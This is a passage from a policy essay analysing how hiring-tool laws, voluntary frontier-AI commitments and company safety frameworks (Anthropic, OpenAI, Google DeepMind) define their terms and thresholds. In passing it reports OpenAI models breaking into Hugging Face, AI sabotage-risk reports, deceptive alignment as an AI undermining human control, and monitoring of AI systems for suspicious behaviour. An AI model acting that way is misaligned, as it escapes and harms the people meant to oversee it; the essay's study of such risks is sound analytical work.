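New York City's council passed its law a year before ChatGPT came out, but the law's definition already covers a language model that scores résumés. The model comes from machine learning, and the law lists a score as an example of a simplified output. The department's rule also requires a computer to have set the inputs or weights to improve a prediction or classification about people. An employer who scores résumés with the model is using it for such a prediction, so an objection that developers trained it to predict text would be weak.

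Written summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a language model reduces each résumé to a paragraph and a recruiter reads only the paragraphs. If the model leaves out an applicant's best job, the applicant may lose the interview without being scored. New York's rule lists scores, tags, recommendations and rankings as simplified outputs, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary summary. Colorado excludes tools used solely to summarise information for human review. But a summary that described an applicant as "unlikely to stay long" would contain a prediction, so the employer would have trouble relying on that exclusion.

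Colorado also excludes some general chatbots that give consumers information, if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The exclusion probably wouldn't protect an employer whose manager pasted job applications into such a chatbot and asked whom to reject, because the manager would be using it for a different purpose.

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. These are not official decisions.

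| Use in hiring | New York City | Colorado from 2027 | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent interviews applicants and rejects some with no human check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model's score counts for 40% and a recruiter's for 60% | Probably not | Yes | Probably not, if the recruiter properly reviews the score |
| A language model summarises résumés for a recruiter | Probably not | Only if the summary contains an inference that affects the outcome | Probably not, if the recruiter also considers other relevant information |
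| An agent finds people who haven't applied and invites some to do so | No | Unclear | Unclear |

All three laws cover an agent that rejects applicants by itself more clearly than software that advises a recruiter. If employers give agents more independence, the laws should therefore cover more of their hiring. But under New York City's guidance, the requirements don't apply to searching a bank of résumés or inviting people to apply, so an agent could pass over a group of people before the city's law protected any of them.

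### Setting the level of influence

These laws have held up well as techniques have changed. The Center for Data Innovation observes that Colorado's and California's rules depend on how people use a system, not on how they build it. New York City's definition lost much of its reach because the department narrowed "substantially assist" before it began enforcing the law, which no change in technology forced it to do.

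It is less clear how much the narrow wording reduced compliance. Some employers may not have known about the law, and others may have counted on weak enforcement. Nobody has measured how many use a hiring tool but limit its weight in decisions to avoid an audit. The main argument against New York's wording is therefore what the rule allows, and the small number of published audits is only secondary evidence.

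Removing words such as "substantially" would revive the task force's dispute over spreadsheets. A legislature could instead change who has to prove how much a tool matters. Colorado's attorney general has the power to issue rules on "materially influence", including presumptions and objective indicators. A rule could presume that any tool that scores or ranks applicants materially influences the decision, unless the employer shows otherwise. An employer could not then avoid the law just by giving the tool a low weight. But the attorney general could also use this power to confine the phrase to a few situations, as New York's department used its own.

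## Voluntary commitments on frontier models and their release

Most of the voluntary commitments that AI companies have made since 2023 apply only to "frontier" models, and no official decides which models those are. The companies therefore have even more discretion than employers in New York City, who can often avoid the law on hiring tools by giving a tool's score less weight.

### How "frontier" entered policy

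The term "frontier AI" became common in policy in July 2023. That month, researchers from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for regulating such AI in a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper defined frontier AI as foundation models so advanced that they "could possess dangerous capabilities" and seriously threaten public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition excluded narrow models, such as one that designs toxic molecules, because the researchers thought more targeted rules would suit them better.

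They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Instead of relying on tests, they suggested, regulators could assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art models might be dangerous and identify those models at first by their training compute. An appendix gave 10^26 FLOP as an example, three months before President Biden's executive order used the same figure.

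The paper therefore used compute to estimate a model's rank, and rank to estimate its danger. The policy texts that followed mostly kept rank or compute and left danger out of the definition. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that their own definition was too imprecise for a regulation and that the set of frontier models would change over time. To keep a definition current, they suggested lowering a compute threshold automatically as new models' benchmark scores improved, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. They also suggested a rule that would cover only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. The rule would narrow as evidence accumulated, but regulators might wrongly exempt a small model with an unusually good algorithm.

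Later in July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined a frontier model as a large, versatile one whose abilities go beyond those of "the most advanced existing models". This definition measures a model's abilities only against those of other models. A slightly more capable model would therefore count as a frontier model even if every existing model were harmless. If three companies had equally dangerous models, none would count, because none would exceed the others.

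The Forum now uses a broader definition for membership. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. If one company releases the world's best model in January 2026 and a competitor releases a better one in March, the January model stays a frontier model until March 2027, when the better one will have been in wide use for a year. The Forum made the definition broad so that more companies could contribute to its work.

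### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said the companies were making them "immediately", but the commitments about particular models did not yet apply to any model on the market. The scope clause, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, limited them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as models more powerful than any yet released. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) quotes the clause's list of released models: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

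Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this focus had a drawback, because it would exempt a new model only as capable as GPT-4.

The clause can be read in two ways today, because "current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each new release.

If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the commitments now cover a very large number of models. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen sixfold a year from the original 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Ho and colleagues' estimate suggests, then after about 3.4 years, in December 2026, a developer would need

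2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 6^3.4 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, this much compute would cost about $70,000. It is also below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The extrapolation is rough, but even if it is off by a factor of ten, a small company could now afford to train a model that beats the 2023 frontier.

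If the frontier moves, the commitments cover only models that are more powerful than any other available when they are released. A company that always releases the second-best model would never have to report on its models, even if they were nearly as dangerous as the leader's. The word "overall" is also hard to apply, since one model may be better at programming and another at biology.

Commentators have described the clause differently. Davis Wright Tremaine took it to cover "only the next generation" of models, meaning those more powerful than the ones listed. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes the reporting commitment as covering major releases more powerful than the state of the art "at the time", which is closer to a threshold that rises as models improve.

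The fixed reading fits the words better, because the clause names products that were on sale when the companies signed. That reading would cover far more models than the companies probably expected. But the reporting commitment applies only to major public releases, so the companies would not need a report for every small model.

The companies also intended the commitments to last only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A signatory could argue that this has happened, since California now requires reports on frontier models. The argument is weak for any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because California doesn't require a report on it.

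### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a new set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

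These commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". If the White House clause is read as referring to a frontier that moves over time, this definition is broader, because the word "match" also covers a company whose model only equals the leader's.

But the Seoul commitments don't specify who decides whether a model matches the most advanced ones, which capabilities count, how close the match must be, or whether a company should compare its model with others on the day of release or later. In effect, each company classifies its own models. The EU AI Act uses almost the same standard for models with systemic risk, but it lets the European Commission reject a company's view of its own model.

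Elsewhere, the commitments address outside checks, stating that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a risk threshold. They set no such requirement for the earlier question of whether the model is a frontier model. A signatory whose models always trail slightly behind the best must therefore publish a framework, but on a literal reading it need not apply that framework to any of its models.

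### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card, which describes a model's testing and limitations. It was almost certainly a frontier model. Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reported that it was also first on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models' answers, with a rating of 1437 against 1406 for the nearest OpenAI model. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* concluded from Google's own description that the model was "clearly in scope".

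The dispute was about when Google had to publish. In Seoul it had agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate ...". It had also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing risks. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer a question about whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model.

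Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available". According to Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google's normal practice is to publish technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments.

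A longer report appeared in late June, but in August 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and objected that Google still would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

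Google has a reasonable defence on timing. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, but sets no deadline for public reports. However, the text does not exempt "experimental" models. The public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people who rely on a model need to know its limitations whatever its developer calls it. The lawmakers' complaint about outside testers was stronger. Under the words "if at all", a company can answer that no outsiders were involved, but it cannot leave the question unanswered for months.

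The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can first use a model, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable. This would close the gap without changing the definition of a frontier model. EU law already partly works this way. Supplying a model free of charge can count as placing it on the market, and calling the model experimental would not by itself change that.

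### Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that spring and said it would not publish a safety report, which it calls a system card, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

This argument fits the wording of the Seoul definition fairly well. If o3 was among the most advanced models and clearly better than GPT-4.1, then GPT-4.1 did not "match or exceed" it. But OpenAI claimed an advantage for o3 and o4-mini on many benchmarks, not all. A critic could reply that GPT-4.1 matched the best models at some tasks, and the Seoul definition is unclear about whether that is enough.

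Whether the White House commitments called for OpenAI to report on GPT-4.1 depends on the meaning of "current". If it refers to the frontier at the time of release, GPT-4.1 was not covered, because it was not more powerful than everything else available in 2025. If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly more powerful. OpenAI advertised it as substantially better at some programming than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and paid graders preferred the websites it made 80% of the time. Under this second reading, OpenAI should have produced a report, provided that GPT-4.1 counted as a major release.

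The Frontier Model Forum's present definition would probably also have included GPT-4.1. To qualify, the model would have had to outperform only models in wide use since spring 2024 or earlier, not o3. OpenAI helped found the Forum, but the Forum uses this definition to decide membership, so OpenAI had no duty to apply it to safety reports.

The table applies each definition to GPT-4.1 and to an imaginary new model that is slightly better than GPT-4.

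| Definition | GPT-4.1 in spring 2025 | Model slightly better than GPT-4, released in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues: could be dangerous | Unclear without tests | Probably not |
| Forum in 2023: exceeds the most advanced models | No | No |
| Forum now: beats all models in wide use for a year | Probably | No |
| White House, frontier fixed at July 2023 | Almost certainly | Yes |
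| White House, moving frontier | No | No |
| Seoul: matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Probably not, though OpenAI made the judgment itself | No |

There is also a practical case for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI did publish a system card for o3 and o4-mini, and reported there that neither reached its "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If these stronger models were below that level, GPT-4.1 probably was too.

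But a system card is useful for more than finding the most dangerous model. A weaker model may have weaker safeguards or reach more people, and it may stay in use for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company kept GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT until February 2026 and did not change software developers' access at that time. Exempting weaker models would also allow a company to publish a full report on its best model and then nothing about a series of slightly weaker ones.

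### Later conduct and the Paris Call

The companies' record since the Seoul summit is mixed. Several published the safety frameworks they had agreed to write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses those frameworks. Companies have reported less regularly on individual models. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the tool, and critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 too short. These examples come from journalists who were looking for lapses, so they don't show how often companies reported on time.

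In November 2026 governments and companies signed another declaration, the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that led up to it. The declaration's main duties for companies apply to "developers of frontier models", but the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not define a frontier model. A reader could use the Seoul definition, since the signatories intend to build on existing frameworks, but the text does not require this.

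The omission matters for some signatories. Black Forest Labs is known for models that generate images, and Synthesia for software that makes videos of artificial presenters. Neither product performs the "wide variety of tasks" that the Seoul definition requires. Under the Paris Call, an image company could consider itself a frontier developer because its models are among the best of their kind, or decide that the duties are meant for other companies.

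Developers of frontier models agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have ways of shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown commitment covers unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The disclosure commitment has no deadline, so a company could again release a model to the public and promise the report for later. The company could also repeat OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 more easily than before, because critics would have no agreed definition to cite.

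The signatories did quickly revise the declaration in other respects. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and was still open to endorsements. The Dutch government's version from the next day lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the urgent priorities.

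Only five of the original 16 Seoul companies appear on either list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The voluntary commitments made in Seoul still apply to the companies that stayed out. Google's commitment to report on its next model therefore still depends on whether Google thinks that model matches the most advanced ones.

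## Company safety frameworks and the thresholds they rewrite

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before they promised to do so in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks. A framework names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, describes how the company will test for it, and specifies precautions for models that reach the threshold.

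Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic compared what such people could achieve in up to a year using the model to what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. A model that reached the threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having reached it.

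These definitions are based on capabilities, but each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own models and can amend its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safety precautions. The policy had no firm threshold for AI that does AI research. Its main test of autonomy was about self-replication, and a model needed stronger precautions if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and gaining resources on its own.

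In October 2024, Anthropic turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further testing, because it no longer thought this level of ability required the stronger precautions. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it has since rewritten several times. The table uses "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computation.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
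|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Lower threshold: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher threshold: AI that can dramatically speed up progress, to about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
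| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, but clearly about progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that automation plausibly explains and that seems likely to increase further |

The 1,000-fold figure came from three estimates of yearly progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic multiplied a 4.2-fold gain from more computation by a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after pretraining, which gives about 35. Two years of such progress in one year would be a gain of about 1,200-fold (35²), or roughly 1,000.

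Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer uses a fixed baseline. To meet the threshold, progress must be both twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. If progress sped up after 2024 for a reason other than AI, such as more staff, the threshold is now higher than it was in 2025.

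The July revision also clarified that the doubling is measured against the earlier pace of progress, not the pace expected without AI tools. For example, AI tools might keep AI research at its former pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that because good ideas were running out. This would not meet the threshold, even though the tools had doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue at the same rate, whereas it wanted the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement. It admitted that this idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

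### Effective compute

Companies also have to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from later training and tools.

Suppose a company uses twice as much computation as before and a method three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown sixfold, so the new model needs testing. A rule that counted only operations, like the American laws on frontier models, would measure a twofold increase.

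Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so it intended its tests to raise an alarm when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided the alarm, effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next test, reaching no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level.

Anthropic disclosed in a review of its first year under the policy that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such margins. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 dropped the numerical buffer and extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic still used calendar time to account for improvements after pretraining because it had no good way to convert them into effective compute.

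Version 3.4 no longer uses effective compute to decide when to test. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Effective compute appears only in a footnote that illustrates what doubling the rate of progress means.

At the historical rate, this change makes little difference to the timing. More computation and better algorithms together gave growth of about 4.2 × 2.8 ≈ 11.8-fold a year, so a fourfold increase took

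log 4 ÷ log 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years, or about seven months.

But if the pace of progress doubled, a fourfold increase would take about three and a half months. The old rule would then have required tests twice as often, while the schedule for risk reports would stay the same. The requirement to analyse significantly more capable models could make up for this, but Anthropic decides which models qualify.

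### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. This is a particular problem when a company has to show that a model hasn't reached a threshold. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could rule out automated research by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out automated research, but the result didn't prove that the model could replace a researcher.

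In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its system card relied mainly on a staff survey, in which none of 16 respondents thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. (These survey figures are the commonly reported ones and are worth checking against the system card.)

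The respondents were useful judges because they knew the work well, but they were judging their own employer's model. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a large staff, a result of zero would be statistically compatible with about one in six employees holding the opposite view.

Anthropic partly made up for this uncertainty by publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite. The current policy has no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but it has a separate one for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage.

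The new threshold depends on the pace of progress, which is also hard to judge. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from Anthropic's private figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

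In Version 3.4's example, normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, and doubled progress is an 81-fold gain (9²). An acceleration of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold (9^1.97). No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold with confidence.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where research is heading.

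A company that counts expected progress can prepare before that progress appears in benchmarks, but its decision is harder for outsiders to check. METR, for example, saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of Anthropic's redactions.

### What happens when Anthropic reaches the threshold

The precautions have changed more than the threshold. Once a model reached the dramatic acceleration threshold, version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security that could stop a foreign state from stealing it. Version 3.4 recommends roughly this level of security for the whole industry, but Anthropic says that on its own it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations.

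The company's own plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, and AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and to write risk reports that outsiders will review. These measures are substantial, but a company could complete them all and still be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its models.

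On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. The 2023 policy would have required a pause for much the same reason. Version 3.4 leaves the decision to Anthropic, except in two situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

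### OpenAI's categories and the critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Version 2, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. (The wording on persuasion and self-improvement described here is as commonly reported and is worth checking against the two frameworks.)

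OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and chose to handle it through its rules for users and model behaviour. There is a reasonable case for this, because the harm from political propaganda depends less on how convincing one message is than on who sends it and how widely. But usage rules apply only after release, so they can't stop a release as a threshold can. Anthropic also left persuasion out of version 2.2 of its framework, explaining in a footnote that it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

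OpenAI's self-improvement category now covers part of what its autonomy category used to cover. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical", the top level, is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Anthropic's highest research threshold requires a twofold acceleration rather than a fivefold one, so the same progress could pass Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's.

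OpenAI's models moved quickly through its cybersecurity levels. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. This avoids arguments about whether a score is high enough, but it means taking unnecessary precautions with some models.

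After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts argued that the models had already reached the Critical level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) says OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* is less direct. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model. Without such safeguards, OpenAI would have to stop development, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are sufficient.

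On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model to do so, citing its ability, with suitable tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

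By then OpenAI had acted on the August warning by pausing some frontier training and starting to rewrite its framework, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. New monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company says the team still exists.

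In this case the threshold worked as intended, since OpenAI took burdensome precautions before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. But the framework has no level above Critical, so Astra and a much more dangerous successor would get the same rating. That is a good reason to rewrite the framework, though a company that changes its rules just as a model reaches the top level will naturally attract suspicion.

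No replacement for version 2 appears to be public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's current safeguards, including isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. These are current practices, so they don't replace thresholds that commit the company to act when a future model reaches them.

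### Google DeepMind's reorganised risks

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The second version, from February 2025, dropped autonomy as a separate category and grouped risks under misuse and deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

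The research threshold also changed. In 2024, Google DeepMind gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of what would meet it. Later versions refer to a substantial acceleration compared with historical rates. (This wording is as commonly reported and is worth checking against the frameworks.) The looser text is less likely to tie the company to a poor measure of progress, but it gives outsiders no number to hold it to.

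Google DeepMind published its latest framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, explains that the new version merges misalignment with machine-learning research. This makes sense because an AI system that does a company's research is also well placed to sabotage it. Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside the existing critical ones. The analysis considers these an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

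It also points out that Google DeepMind released version 3.1 without a press release, unlike the earlier versions. The company did add a note on the tracked levels to its September 2025 announcement of version 3.0, but readers have to compare the documents to find everything that changed. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a change log and marked-up copies of most new versions.

### Whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier

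A separate dispute is about a promise that may never have been written down. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised better results than GPT-4 on common benchmarks. Some people in AI safety objected that the company had promised not to advance the frontier. They relied mostly on private conversations, and an early investor said publicly that he had come away with a similar understanding. (This account follows common reports of the dispute and is worth checking against the original posts.)

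Anthropic's written policy contains no such promise. The 2023 version stated that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more capable models but to make their use safe. It committed Anthropic to pause if its precautions fell behind, so the company could build the world's best model as long as they were ready.

So the charge that Anthropic broke a published commitment is weak. The complaint that it let supporters and recruits believe it would stay behind its competitors is harder to dismiss, but depends on what people said in private. The word "frontier" is also ambiguous. If someone promised not to advance it "meaningfully" and then released a model slightly better than GPT-4, both they and their critics could claim to be right.

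Anthropic now says that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier. In Version 3.4, it promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of what its competitors are about to build.

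### Correction or loosening

Critics of these revisions argue that a framework was meant to bind the company in advance, and that a promise is worth little if the company can change it when it becomes hard to keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, says one original goal was to create "forcing functions", so that a company would have to finish its precautions before it could train a more capable model. If the company can change the threshold instead, it has less reason to finish those precautions quickly.

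The usual defense of rewriting thresholds is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good ones. Anthropic wrote at the time that an attempt to define all future levels would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". Keeping a bad threshold can mean wasting effort on harmless models or missing dangerous ones.

This reply works well for some of the changes. Anthropic had a risk-based reason for demoting the self-replication test, and version 3.1 removed a real ambiguity between faster progress and more productive researchers. The July revision looks more suspicious, because Anthropic narrowed the threshold a week before the date on which METR thought the company's models might have crossed it. But four months later Anthropic declared that the narrower threshold had been met, which would be unlikely if it had rewritten the text to avoid that result.

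The reply doesn't justify the weaker promise to pause, because Anthropic based that change on competition, not on new evidence about what its models could do. In 2023 it wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". By version 2.2 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

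Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That could be true, but the company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about these limits is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

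Version 3 did add some obligations. Anthropic must obtain outside review when a risk report on a model that crosses the research threshold leaves out important information. It also publishes safety goals and reports whether it has met them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by developing an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that performs at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounties. Such goals can push a company to work faster, but missing one doesn't stop it from releasing a model.

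### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 turns part of this voluntary system into law. A large frontier developer must follow its published framework or risk a civil penalty. As commonly reported, it must also publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, a deadline worth checking against the statute. The law makes it harder to ignore or quietly change a framework, but a company can still raise its thresholds or weaken its precautions if it explains why.

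The framework a company must follow by law may also be a different document from its best-known safety policy. In a footnote to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will address SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in "separate compliance frameworks". That definition covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's own. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and in version 3.4 it refers more generally to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not necessarily violate its duty to follow its legal framework.

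SB 53 and Anthropic's voluntary policy also cover different models, because Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous abilities apply regardless of how much computation was used to train a model. A Claude model below SB 53's compute threshold could still meet Anthropic's threshold for help with biological weapons, and only the voluntary policy would call for precautions.

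## Artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI made a safety promise that depended on how close other developers were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company worried that developers would race through the last stage of AGI development without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

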